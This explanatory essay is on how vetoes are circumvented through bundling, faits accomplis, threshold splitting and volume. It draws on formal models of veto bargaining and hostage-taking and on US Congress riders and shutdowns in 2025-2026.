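# How Vetoes Are Circumvented: Bundling, Riders, Faits Accomplis and Incremental Steps

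## What a veto protects, and how it can fail

A veto is the power to stop a decision by withholding consent. Presidents hold vetoes over bills, each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution, and voters hold one wherever a school district needs a referendum to pass its budget. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) adds less obvious cases, such as a legislature that must take or leave a treaty, or a boss who can accept or reject a subordinate's plan. In all of these cases, one side writes the proposal and the other can only accept or reject it.

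A veto holder can end up with the thing she objects to even though nobody overrules her. The other side may tie it to something she needs, do it before she can object, split it into steps too small to need her consent, or hide it in more text than she can read.

Three terms help distinguish these tactics. The proposer decides what goes to the veto holder, in what form and when. The veto holder is the person or body whose consent the proposal needs, and who can refuse it but not rewrite it. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, calls this a "simple" veto and gives the US president as the standard example. The fallback is whatever happens if the veto holder refuses. Often the existing state of affairs continues, but refusing a budget can leave an agency with last year's money or with none, depending on the law.

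A veto point is a stage in a decision at which one actor's refusal stops it. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, used the idea to explain why health policy differed between countries where doctors had similar aims. Elite private practitioners in Sweden, France and Switzerland all resisted the growth of government health insurance. By 1970 Sweden had a national scheme, regulated fees and paid its hospital doctors salaries, while the Swiss government had still not managed to enact a national scheme. Professional strength can't explain the difference, because Swedish doctors were scarcer than Swiss ones and about as well organised. Immergut attributed it to the stages a bill had to pass. Once a Swedish cabinet with a secure majority had decided on a bill, nobody could stop it at a later stage, whereas Swiss opponents could force a law to a referendum. The number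 of veto points doesn't fully determine the outcome, though. *Veto Points Revisited*, a comparison of health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, describes a Slovak government that passed a radical reform even though the opposition had more chances to block it than in Hungary.

### What a veto is worth

The standard account is Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They had in mind an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget voters will pass and alone decides what goes on the ballot. The logic is easier to see with a single veto holder and policies arranged along a line.

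Suppose each possible policy is a number. The veto holder's ideal is 1, and she likes a policy less the farther it is from 1. The fallback is 0. A proposal at 2 is as far from her ideal as the fallback is, so she is indifferent between accepting and refusing it. She likes everything between 0 and 2 at least as much as the fallback, and she refuses anything above 2. In general, if the fallback is q and her ideal p is above it, she accepts anything from q to 2p − q. A proposer whose ideal is 5 therefore offers 2, or slightly less, and she accepts.

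If the fallback moves to −1 and nothing else changes, refusing leaves her 2 away from her ideal, so she accepts anything up to 3, and the outcome is 3. She ends up twice as far from her ideal as before, although her right to refuse has not changed.

| Fallback | What she accepts | What a proposer who wants 5 obtains | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
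| 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
| −3 | −3 to 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the last row, the veto has no effect. A veto guarantees only that its holder does no worse than the fallback, so the worse the fallback is, the less the veto protects her.

If each side knows exactly what the other wants, she apparently can't turn down 2 and hold out for 1. Cameron and McCarty report a result by the political scientist David Primo that the proposer makes the same offer however many rounds the bargaining runs. She would do better if she could bind herself beforehand to refuse everything except 1, because the proposer prefers 1 to 0 and would give in. Miller works through this case but concedes that it isn't clear how an executive could make such a threat believable.

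In the model, when both sides are fully informed, the proposer never offers anything that the holder would refuse. The holder therefore never uses her veto, yet it has pulled the outcome from 5 down to 2. As Cameron and McCarty stress, this means that observers can't judge how strong a veto is from the number of vetoes. A long run of approvals could come from a veto that works perfectly or from one that the proposer has learned to get round.

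### The evidence from school budgets

Economists could test the model unusually directly in Oregon. A school district there could levy up to a set amount without a referendum, but needed one to go higher. The law based this fallback amount on the district's 1916 spending, raised by 6 per cent a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with current school costs. In many districts it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low fallback amount would spend more.

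*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) notes that some districts had to close their schools for several months after voters turned a budget down. Such closures were rare, as the model predicts. Of the 111 districts in the paper's 1971 sample, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. The paper's estimates supported the model, and earlier work it summarises had found that the superintendent's threat was strongest where the fallback was too small to keep schools open.

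They also found that voters were largely unaware of the state aid their district would receive, and that spending was a good deal higher as a result. Part of the reason is that aid counts toward the fallback, so voters who overlooked it thought refusal would leave the schools poorer than it would, and accepted more spending. A veto holder's answer therefore depends on what she believes the fallback is.

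The best test came from a rule change in Oregon. From 1987 to 1990, a school district whose budget failed kept at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited districts' use of the fallback as a threat to win approval for large budgets. Two of these three economists devised the theory they were testing, but Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, reached a similar view of Oregon's large districts in the early 1980s. In their account, these districts used low fallbacks and the implied threat of school closures to get more money than voters wanted to spend.

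A proposer with the power to exploit a bad fallback doesn't always use it, or perhaps can't get away with using it in a small district. In 544 New York school districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted.

### Four conditions

Romer and Rosenthal's setting is, in most respects, kind to the veto holder. Voters face one question at a time, before anyone spends the money. They know what the proposal would cost them. The law fixes the fallback, and the proposer can't touch it. Real veto holders often lack some of this, and the ways in which they lack it correspond to the main tactics for getting round them. For a veto to protect its holder, four things have to be true:

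1. Each matter comes to her separately. Bundling removes this condition, because she can then refuse the measure she dislikes only by refusing another that she wants.
2. It comes to her before it happens. The fait accompli removes this condition, because by the time she can object the act is complete and refusing it means paying to undo it.
3. Everything that matters to her is large enough to need her consent. Threshold splitting removes this condition by dividing one change into parts that each fall below the size at which anybody has to ask her.
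4. She can understand the proposal in the time allowed. Sheer volume removes this condition, because she must then answer without knowing what she is agreeing to.

Bundling and the fait accompli both make refusal worse for the veto holder. Suppose a measure she dislikes is worth −2 to her and one she wants is worth 3. If she is asked about the disliked measure alone, she can refuse and lose nothing. If she is asked about the pair, refusing means giving up the 3. Packaging thus has the same effect as the change in the law that moved her fallback from 0 to −1. So does a completed act, because refusing now brings the burden of reversing it. Threshold splitting and volume leave her fallback unchanged. Splitting means she is never asked, and volume means she is asked in a form she can't understand.

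The tactics can also reinforce one another. In the 1970s Congress was considering a bill to make every federal programme justify its whole budget from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this might strengthen the agencies. Committees with too many reviews to do would become less strict, and if a majority was unwilling to lose a programme, the agency's best argument would be that the programme would get nothing without an approved budget.

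The four conditions don't guarantee a good result. Even if all of them hold, she still accepts 3 when the fallback is −1. The third condition is also in tension with Romer and Rosenthal's proof that voters can be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. If the official can go as far as 0.8 on the line on his own authority, the fallback becomes 0.8, she accepts nothing above 1.2, and she ends up 0.2 from her ideal instead of 1. A rule that requires her consent for everything gives her more chances to refuse but may leave her with a worse fallback.

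### Circumvention and what resembles it

A proposer circumvents a veto by packaging, timing, dividing or presenting a matter in a way that leaves the veto holder worse off, by her own judgement, than if the same matter had come to her under the four conditions. It counts as circumvention only if the veto stays in force and nobody overrules her.

This leaves out several ways of getting past a veto holder. Overriding openly defeats her refusal under a rule that allows it, as when two-thirds of each house of the US Congress pass a bill over the president's objection. Abolition removes her veto power. Persuasion changes what she wants or believes, so that she would now agree to the bare question too. It shades into circumvention when the proposer knowingly exploits a mistake on which her agreement rests, like the Oregon voters' ignorance of state aid, because the fourth condition then fails.

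Compromise changes the proposal. A proposer who wanted 5 and offered 2 has compromised, however little the veto holder gains by it. Miller points out that the side making the take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps almost all of the benefit from such a deal. That may be unfair, but the veto holder would have accepted 2 with all four conditions in place, so nobody has circumvented her veto.

The case is harder to classify when a proposer first lowers the fallback from 0 to −1 and then offers 3. If lowering it required the veto holder's consent and the proposer went ahead without it, that step was a fait accompli and counts as circumvention. If the law let the proposer lower it freely, her veto never covered that step, and her complaint is about how little the veto covers.

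A veto holder may gladly sign a package even when it circumvents her veto. Suppose the same two measures are worth 3 and −2 to her, so the package is worth 1 and she signs. Whether it circumvents her veto over the second measure depends on what would have happened to the first one alone. If the proposer dislikes the first measure and would offer it only in exchange for the second, separate decisions would have left her with neither, and the package is an ordinary trade that benefits her. If the proposer also wanted the first measure and would have put it forward anyway, separate decisions would have given her the full 3. The package then leaves her 2 worse off, and the proposer has used a measure both sides wanted as leverage. She is equally glad to sign in both cases. The difference is the proposer's willingness to go ahead with the first measure alone, which outsiders can rarely observe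 and the proposer has every reason to understate.

The other awkward case is the small step that nobody meant as part of a series. Suppose only changes larger than 0.5 need her consent, and six officials who have never spoken to each other each move the policy up by 0.4, taking it from 0 to 2.4. If asked about each step, she would have welcomed the first two, been indifferent to the third and refused the rest. She would also have refused a single move from 0 to 2.4, because 2.4 is farther from her ideal than 0 is.

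Her veto has failed as completely as if someone had planned it, but nobody has circumvented it under the definition above, because no proposer arranged the steps. It seems right to distinguish failure from circumvention. A rule against only deliberate evasion would leave her at 2.4, while a rule that treated every small step as evasion would wrongly accuse five or six people. But if the sixth official knows the running total and chooses 0.4 because 0.6 would have required asking her, that last step is a circumvention, whatever the first five were.

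## Bundling as trade and bundling as extortion

A veto holder who signs a package whose two parts are worth 3 and −2 to her may be striking a bargain or giving in to a threat. In a logroll, each side accepts something it dislikes in return for something it values more. In hostage-taking, one side will agree to a measure both want only if the veto holder also accepts one she would refuse on its own. Logrolls are an ordinary part of politics. Casella and Macé (2020) point out that legislators in the US Congress trade support on one decision for support on another, and that states strike similar deals in international organisations.

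A bundle is a trade if the person with the veto would accept the rest of it even if the part both sides want were already guaranteed, and it is extortion if she would not. Say a governor and a legislature both want to repair a dam, and the legislature adds a stadium that she dislikes. She would refuse the stadium if the repair were guaranteed, so the legislature is using the dam as a hostage. If the legislature also adds a hospital that she wants more than she dislikes the stadium, she would accept both additions even with the repair guaranteed, and the package is a trade, or logroll.

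In practice the two sides often dispute the answer. In 2013 Republicans in Congress threatened not to raise the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing, unless President Obama accepted changes to benefit programmes, and he accused them of holding the country hostage. Fox and Polborn (2022), in *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation*, start from this dispute and remark that people accused of hostage-taking see themselves as protecting their core positions. By this test, Obama's charge holds only if the Republicans also wanted the limit raised, and a party that admits this weakens its own threat.

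The test also fails when one measure can't work without the other. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of a legislature that votes for more teachers and then, in a separate vote, refuses the taxes to pay for them. The teachers can't be guaranteed without the money, so it makes no sense to ask whether she would accept the taxes if the teachers were already guaranteed. It seems better to treat such a pair as a single measure.

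### Fox and Polborn's model

In the model of Fox and Polborn, one party controls the legislature and another controls the executive. The legislature writes a bill out of five possible projects:

- The universal project gives each party a benefit of u.
- Each party has a good partisan project, which gives that party B and costs the other 1 − B, where B is more than a half.
- Each party also has a bad partisan project, which gives that party b and costs the other 1 − b, where b is less than a half.

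A project is "good" if it benefits its party more than it hurts the other, and "bad" if it hurts the other more. All projects lapse after one period, so if nothing passes, both parties get 0.

Take B = 0.8, b = 0.4 and u = 1. Under an absolute veto, the executive must accept or reject the whole bill, and she accepts anything that leaves her with at least 0. The legislature therefore puts the universal project and both of its own partisan projects in one bill. Its side gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and she gets 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, so she signs. This is hostage-taking, because if the universal project were secure, she would refuse the other two, which lower her payoff by 0.8.

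The alternative, which Fox and Polborn call the neutral bill, contains the universal project and both good projects. It gives each side 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Without the universal project, each side would still gain 0.6 from the exchange, so the neutral bill contains a genuine logroll.

A package isn't necessarily a trade just because it includes a concession to the veto holder. If B were 0.7 and u were 0.5, the legislature would send her a bill containing the universal project, its own two projects and her good one. Apart from the universal project, she would get 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.2. She would refuse that combination of three projects if she could, even though it includes one she wants.

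An item veto, which Fox and Polborn call a line-item veto, lets the executive strike parts of a bill and sign the rest. Extortion no longer works because she would strike both of the legislature's projects. The logroll fails too, because she would keep her own good project in the neutral bill and strike the legislature's. The legislature expects this and leaves her project out. Only the universal project passes, and each side gets 1.0. Their total of 2.0 is less than the 2.4 they get under extortion.

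With B = 0.6, b = 0.2 and u = 1.3, the ranking reverses. The legislature can again force through both of its projects and gets 2.1, while the executive gets 0.1.

| | First example: legislature, executive | Total | Second example: legislature, executive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | 2.2, 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.1, 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Item veto | 1.0, 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3, 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Neutral bill | 1.6, 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3.0 |

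The difference comes from the two projects that the legislature forces through. The legislature's side gains B + b from them and the executive's side loses 2 − B − b, so they add to the total only if B + b exceeds 1. In the first example B + b is 1.2, so the projects that extortion forces through increase the total. In the second it is 0.8, so they reduce it.

These totals matter to a party that doesn't yet know which branch it will control. In the first example, a party with an equal chance of controlling either branch expects 1.2 under the absolute veto and 1.0 under the item veto. But an executive already in office gets five times as much with the item veto, and the other side's large gains from extortion would be a poor reason for her to prefer it.

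Less intuitively, Fox and Polborn find that the more both sides value the universal project, the more the legislature can load onto it. If they are right, the most necessary bills are the most open to abuse. In the first example, if u were 0.7, the executive would refuse the legislature's two projects, because 0.7 − 0.8 is negative. The legislature would have to add her good project to get her signature, leaving it with 1.7 and her with 0.7. If u were 0.9, the legislature could drop her project again, leaving it with 2.1 and her with 0.1. The total would fall from 2.4 to 2.2 even though the project both want had become more valuable.

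### A veto that allows trades but blocks extortion

Fox and Polborn propose an alternating line-item veto to keep the trade and remove the threat. The executive and the legislature take turns striking projects from the bill, starting with the executive, and neither may add anything. The process ends when one side strikes nothing or no projects remain.

If the legislature sends the neutral bill in the first example, the executive could strike the legislature's good project and gain 0.2. But the legislature would then strike hers, leaving her with 1.0 from the universal project alone instead of 1.6 from the whole bill. So she leaves the bill as it is. If the legislature adds its bad project, she strikes only that, and the neutral bill remains. If it sends only its own projects with the universal one, she can strike them all without losing anything, and the legislature gets 1.0. The legislature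 therefore can't do better than the neutral bill.

Fox and Polborn know of no government that uses this rule. Political scientists have attributed a related one to Colombia, Panama and Paraguay, where the rest of a partly vetoed bill takes effect only if the legislature approves it in a separate vote. Under that rule, the executive can become the hostage-taker. Given the neutral bill, she strikes the legislature's good project and returns the universal project with her own. The legislature gets 0.8 by approving and nothing by refusing, so it approves. A legislature that foresees this sends only the universal project, and both sides get what they would under the ordinary item veto.

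All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an item. If the legislature decides how to divide a bill and the executive can strike only whole sections, the legislature can put everything into one section, which leaves the executive with only the absolute veto. None of these vetoes helps when one party controls both branches, because the executive then doesn't want to strike anything. The totals also give the two parties equal weight, which Fox and Polborn defend for a society of two blocs of similar size. Where a party wins both branches because most people want its projects, even its "bad" projects may benefit far more voters than they hurt.

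### What changes when the parties meet again

Parties that expect to alternate in power might agree to pass the neutral bill every year, whoever is in charge, with a single breach ending the agreement for good. A party is most tempted to cheat when it controls both branches. In the first example, it could then get 2.2 this year instead of 1.6, but in every later year it would get the average payoff without cooperation instead of 1.6.

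If one party holds both branches half of the time, that average is 1.2 under the absolute veto, 1.1 under the item veto and 1.4 under the alternating veto. A breach therefore lowers the yearly payoff most under the item veto, by 0.5, and least under the alternating veto, by 0.2. Fox and Polborn's formula implies that cooperation can last if the parties value next year's payoff at a large enough fraction of this year's, which is at least 0.55 under the item veto, 0.60 under the absolute veto and 0.75 under the alternating veto.

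So the rule that does best when the parties exploit each other is the worst at keeping them from doing so, because it makes a breakdown of cooperation less harmful to them. In the second example, the absolute veto and no veto support cooperation equally well, with a threshold of 0.60 against 0.67 for the item veto. Fox and Polborn infer that limiting what a bill may contain, or keeping the debt ceiling out of negotiations, could weaken cooperation between parties. They also offer the result as one reason item vetoes have had little measured effect on spending in US states, since parties that cooperate pass the same bill under either rule.

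This part of the argument is more fragile than the rest because it relies on a punishment that lasts for ever. Two parties stuck in a bad pattern would have strong reason to negotiate an end to it, and if they expect to do so, the threat is much weaker.

### An agenda setter facing a group

In Fox and Polborn's model, one person holds the veto. Many vetoes belong to a group that decides by majority, such as an electorate or a chamber of parliament, and a group is easier to lead to an outcome it doesn't want. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda setter who alone makes proposals. In each round, voters choose between his proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The default after the last round takes effect.

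Ali and colleagues prove that the proposer gets his favourite policy, whatever the initial default, if three conditions hold. He must be free to choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. There must be enough rounds, and voters must learn in time which round is the last. And for every policy except his favourite, there must be another that both he and a majority prefer, a property the paper calls manipulability. Without manipulability, he fails to get his favourite policy from at least some initial defaults. The voters in the model are not naive, and the proposer can't commit in advance to later proposals.

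Their example has four policies and can arise with as few as three voters.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z and there are three rounds. In the last round he will propose the policy he likes best among those that can win, so a default of z becomes y, y becomes x, and x becomes w. With two rounds left, if the default is y and he proposes x, approval leads to w and refusal leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they approve. By the same reasoning, a default of z with two rounds left ends in x. In the first round he proposes y. Approval leads to w and refusal leads to x, so voters 1 and 3 approve.

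The outcome is w, his favourite, even though all three voters prefer z, where they started. Nobody made a mistake. Voters 1 and 3 can't rely on later majorities to stop at z, so they settle for what looks like the lesser evil.

This could not happen to a single veto holder, because she can refuse in every round and keep z. Primo's result implies that extra rounds do not change the outcome for her.

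The agenda setter is even stronger if he can attach transfers or local spending to any proposal. The problem then becomes manipulable under every voting rule that gives no individual a veto. Three rounds are enough for any majority requirement up to two-thirds, and larger majorities require more rounds. The result fails under unanimity, because every voter then holds a veto. In the simplest case, where the group divides a fixed sum, he can take the shares of one part of the group in each round, with the votes of those whose shares he leaves alone, until he has everything. He only needs to be able to offer transfers, and in equilibrium he doesn't pay anybody.

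Linking issues works in a similar way. If policy varies along a single line, an agenda setter can't improve on any point between his own ideal and the middle voter's. With three or more separate issues, there is almost always some change that he and a majority both prefer, until he reaches his ideal. So Ali and colleagues conclude that an agenda setter with one or two contested issues gains by adding a third, even one the group has already settled as he wishes, because reopening it gives him something to bargain with.

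He also needs the deadline. If the group can keep reconsidering indefinitely, he does no better than with a single proposal, and sometimes worse. In the example he would get only y, because a majority would refuse to move from y to x, knowing that w would follow. He therefore has a reason to invent a crisis or to tie his issue to something with a deadline, such as the debt ceiling.

Real bargainers may not calculate like this. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) hypothesizes that complexity leads people to propose and support equal divisions even where theory predicts that one party can dictate. Fox and Polborn note, in discussing their own model, that people in experiments who make take-it-or-leave-it offers tend to give away more than they need to, and that people who receive them sometimes turn down a gain. Both behaviours would soften extortion,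 but how much is harder to guess for professional politicians, who have time and staff to work out the moves.

### The case for bundling

Defenders of bundling argue first that it makes compromise possible. Suppose there are three voters and three projects, each of which gives one voter 5 and costs each of the others 2. If the group votes on the projects separately, each fails two to one, but passing all three together leaves everyone 1 better off. Casella and Macé's *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020), a review of the theory and the related experiments, describes this kind of case. It reports that when voters in laboratory experiments decided on projects one at a time, earlier projects passed more often than later ones. A package avoids that problem because nobody has to trust the others to return a favour.

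But the agenda setter who assembles the package can abuse the same device. He could add a fourth project that costs each voter 0.5, and the bill would still pass. The economists Câmara and Eguia have shown that he has even more room if he can divide projects as well as combine them. Suppose the gain is 3 and the cost is still 2, so that the three projects together would leave everyone 1 worse off and the group would reject them. The agenda setter cuts each project in half and writes three bills, each combining half of one project with half of another. Each bill gives two voters 0.5 and costs the third 2, so each passes two to one. All three projects go ahead in full, and every voter loses 1. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* shows that nearly every issue in a successful bundle may lack majority support, and that splitting the bundle only partly doesn't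 solve the problem.

The executive who accepts 0.2 gains compared with nothing, and defenders of bundling can reply that nobody forces her to sign. But she would have had 1.0 if the legislature hadn't tied the projects together.

Even a trade that both parties freely want can hurt people outside it. In 1973 the political scientists Riker and Brams constructed an example with three voters and six proposals. Without trading, all six pass and each voter gets a payoff of 2. Two voters then swap votes so that two proposals fail, which raises their payoffs to 4 each and drops the third voter's to −4. The third voter can now gain by trading with one of them and then the other. Each swap benefits both voters who make it, but after all three, every proposal has failed and everyone gets 0.

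A veto for every affected person would prevent this, because the third voter could have blocked the first swap. In practice, the people harmed by a deal between a legislature and an executive often have no part in negotiating it.

Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) presented vote trading as the way groups overcome the defects of majority voting. Casella and Macé find much weaker support for its benefits in their review. If voters may trade in groups of any size, some sequence of trades always leads to an outcome where nobody wants to trade further and no alternative would benefit everybody. But if one outcome would beat every other in a majority vote, it is the one the group would have reached without trading, and trading may lead to a different one. The results are worse if voters are assumed to be more far-sighted. Buying votes for money does good only under strong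 assumptions.

They conclude that trading and selling votes are typically inefficient. They are more hopeful about schemes that give each voter a fixed stock of votes to spread over several decisions, so people can put more weight on what matters to them without making deals. These schemes keep much of the appeal of logrolling without letting anyone hold a measure hostage, though they suit a committee better than a president and a legislature.

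*Legislative hostage-taking*, a two-period model of bargaining and elections presented at a University of Lausanne seminar, argues that bundling can serve the public even when it is used as a threat. In the model, a minority party refuses to pass a policy both parties want unless a divisive one passes too. The paper concludes that the threat is credible only if the divisive policy benefits the voter, that the voter always gains when hostage-taking happens, and that she would gain if it happened more often. The model also allows the parties to distort policy wastefully, which may leave her worse off.

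The result concerns the voter, but the veto holder still gives up something she would rather keep. It also depends on voters being able to tell a popular demand from an unpopular one and voting accordingly. If the demand is obscure or its burden falls on a minority, this check is weaker and the result becomes doubtful.

Bundling can also do harm before any package exists. Lee (2020), in *Gridlock, leverage, and policy bundling*, shows that a party may block a measure that everyone prefers to the status quo so that it can tie the measure to a divisive one later, since passing it now would give up that leverage. In his model, this happens more often in periods of economic stability, and it produces more deadlock than the voter would like because she can't commit to punishing those who cause it. This result is compatible with the benign view of hostage-taking, because the voter may gain when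 the demand succeeds and still lose while the shared measure waits. But bundling is usually defended as a way to get things done, and here the prospect of a bundle keeps the shared measure from passing.

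## Riders on must-pass bills in the US Congress

A rider is a provision attached to a bill on another subject, so that a president who wants the bill has to accept the rider too. Riders are usually attached to must-pass bills, whose failure both sides badly want to avoid. Congress faces at least one such bill each year because the government needs funding.

### Why a funding bill is hard to refuse

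Congress funds most of the day-to-day work of federal agencies through 12 annual appropriations bills. The money usually lasts for one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September. If a bill doesn't become law in time, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, or stopgap, which typically keeps agencies running at the previous year's rate for weeks or months. If neither becomes law, funding lapses for the agencies the bill covers.

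The Antideficiency Act, a group of statutes, forbids officials to commit money before Congress has appropriated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026) explains that letting staff work commits the government to paying them, so an agency whose funding has lapsed generally has to send them home. It can't use volunteers either, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. An official who wilfully breaks the law risks a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison, although the Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone.

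The fallback is therefore a partial shutdown. Agencies continue work that they can fund with money from earlier years and work that protects life or property. The executive branch also reads the law as allowing work that funded activities depend on, such as processing Social Security payments. Since 2019 the law has provided for federal employees to receive back pay once a lapse ends. Each exception makes it a little easier to refuse a funding bill. The exceptions also give the administration some control over the fallback, because agencies judge which of their functions qualify.

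### Limits on money and changes in the law

A rider can take two legal forms, a limitation or new law. A limitation bars the use of the bill's money for a certain purpose. It leaves the underlying law unchanged and expires with the money. New law changes a statute and stays in force until Congress changes it again. House and Senate rules discourage new law in spending bills, but Congress often includes it anyway.

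This difference determines who has to act next. In November 2025 Congress used the law that ended that autumn's shutdown to redefine hemp, which would make many intoxicating hemp products illegal a year later. The products' defenders have since had to find bills to which they could attach a delay. They won a delay in the stopgap of September 2026, and the White House asked for a further change in the next stopgap. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* quotes the Republican senator Tom Cotton warning that this request would "threaten the entire bill".

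Supporters of a limitation must win it again every year, but this is less of a burden than it sounds because presidents are reluctant to veto the spending bill that contains it. The Hyde Amendment is an example. Representative Henry Hyde secured the first version in 1976. It bars federal health money, chiefly from Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, from paying for most abortions. Congress has renewed it ever since, with changes to the exceptions, which now cover rape, incest and danger to the woman's life. Presidents Clinton and Biden both proposed budgets without it, but Congress kept it. Both signed the spending bills that contained it because a veto would have meant rejecting the health budget.

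Stopgaps make renewal easier still. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) continues the previous year's funding under the same "authority and conditions", and lists by number the few provisions that don't carry over. An old rider therefore stays in force without new wording unless somebody negotiates an explicit exception. By contrast, a ban on Medicaid payments to Planned Parenthood, a large provider of abortions and other health care, lapsed after Republicans put it in their 2025 budget law for a limited time. When a conservative congressman complained in September 2026 that the stopgap hadn't revived the ban, Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, replied that "Hyde is the law of the land", though the Hyde Amendment technically lasts no longer than the money it restricts.

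### What three shutdowns bought

A funding deadline gives leverage to anyone who can block the bill, although discussions of riders usually focus on the problems they cause for presidents. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most legislation, so 41 senators together have something close to a veto. Senate Democrats, then in the minority, used it in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and parts of the government lost their funding three times.

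| Lapse | What Democrats demanded | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 11 November 2025, all 12 bills | An extension of expiring health insurance subsidies | A promised Senate vote on the subsidies, which failed; back pay; the reversal of layoffs made during the lapse and a ban on new ones until 30 January |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026, six bills | Homeland Security money held back while they sought limits on immigration agents | Full-year funding for the other five bills; two more weeks for Homeland Security |
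| 14 February to 30 April 2026, Homeland Security | Limits on immigration agents | Full-year funding for the department without money for immigration enforcement and border operations |

The first of these shutdowns lasted 42 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025), the stopgap failed in the Senate twice before the deadline, and 12 procedural votes to take it up failed afterwards, before it passed with exactly 60 votes. Democrats won only a vote on their main demand, and they lost that vote. Most of their other gains repaired harm that the shutdown had done. The layoffs show how the consequences of not reaching a deal can change during a standoff, because the administration started them after funding lapsed and so made it more harmful to keep refusing.

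The January lapse was caused more by scheduling than by deadlock. The House had combined several bills into one package. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch*, the Senate's changes to the package forced the House to vote again, which took until 3 February. The main change was to separate the Homeland Security bill from the others, so a fight over it no longer threatened funding for defence, health or transport.

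That made the next lapse easier to bear for everyone outside the department, and it lasted 76 days. The pressure also fell mainly on the wrong parts of the department, because Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the border agencies already had money from the 2025 budget law. Republicans then turned to budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. The Senate approved immigration enforcement money that way on 5 June, after 18 hours of votes on amendments, according to Roll Call's *Immigration bill passes without curbs on ‘anti-weaponization’ fund* (2026). Democrats couldn't block that bill, so keeping the money out of the earlier one had only put Republicans to the trouble of using another procedure.

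### Section 157

The most successful recent rider did not cause a shutdown. On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule for all federal grants. It would have let senior political appointees review awards, which had largely been done by career officials and scientific reviewers, and made it easier to cancel existing grants. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. In July Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote to OMB asking for significant changes.

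Collins at first doubted that a stopgap was the right place to deal with the rule, since the rule concerned policy rather than funding. But the rule was due to take effect on 1 October, and the law firm Akin notes in *The House Has Left The Building. Now The Senate Holds The Cards* (2026) that no other bill was likely to pass before then. The House had already passed a stopgap with few additions. On 2 August Senate appropriators from both parties released their own version, whose Section 157 barred the budget office from putting the rule, or any substantially similar one, into force until the stopgap expired on 11 December. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September. The Senate had inserted the stopgap into a House-passed bill on trade with Africa, replacing that bill's original text.

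The National Taxpayers Union's *The Senate CR and the Shutdown Threat* (2026) regards this as a reward for brinkmanship. The group supported the grant rule as a check on waste and objected that Democrats had used the threat of a shutdown before the midterm elections to block it. By the test for extortion set out earlier, the charge is plausible, since Trump needed the government to stay open and would presumably have refused Section 157 on its own. But the Senate version also gave him things the House had left out, including faster money for some navy shipbuilding, though not the $1 billion he wanted to begin a new class of battleships. It isn't clear whether he would have accepted Section 157 in exchange for these if basic funding had been secure.

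The votes also complicate the charge, because both margins were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Some of those members would probably have backed down if Trump had vetoed the bill over the grant rule alone, but the majority was large and had more leverage than the deadline.

House leaders also denied others the same leverage by bringing up the stopgap under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds vote and allows no amendments. Members of the Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-right Republicans, wanted the ordinary procedure, under which they could have held up the bill to force a change to the hemp provision. In Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026), Cole calls this an attempt "to blackmail the rest of us". But the two-thirds requirement meant that leaders also needed Democratic votes, so they had to keep Section 157.

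The rider achieved less than the votes suggest. Within three weeks of its signing, the White House was considering an executive order that would have let political appointees block grants by the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. Collins wrote to the officials concerned on 22 September, and by the next day the White House was reportedly backing away. Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming* treats the episode as a test of the rider's limits. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by a biologists' association that opposes the rule, also reports that some agencies were writing parts of the rule into their own policies, which a ban addressed to the budget office may not reach. It credits public comments with persuading the National Science Foundation to drop similar provisions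 from its draft guidance.

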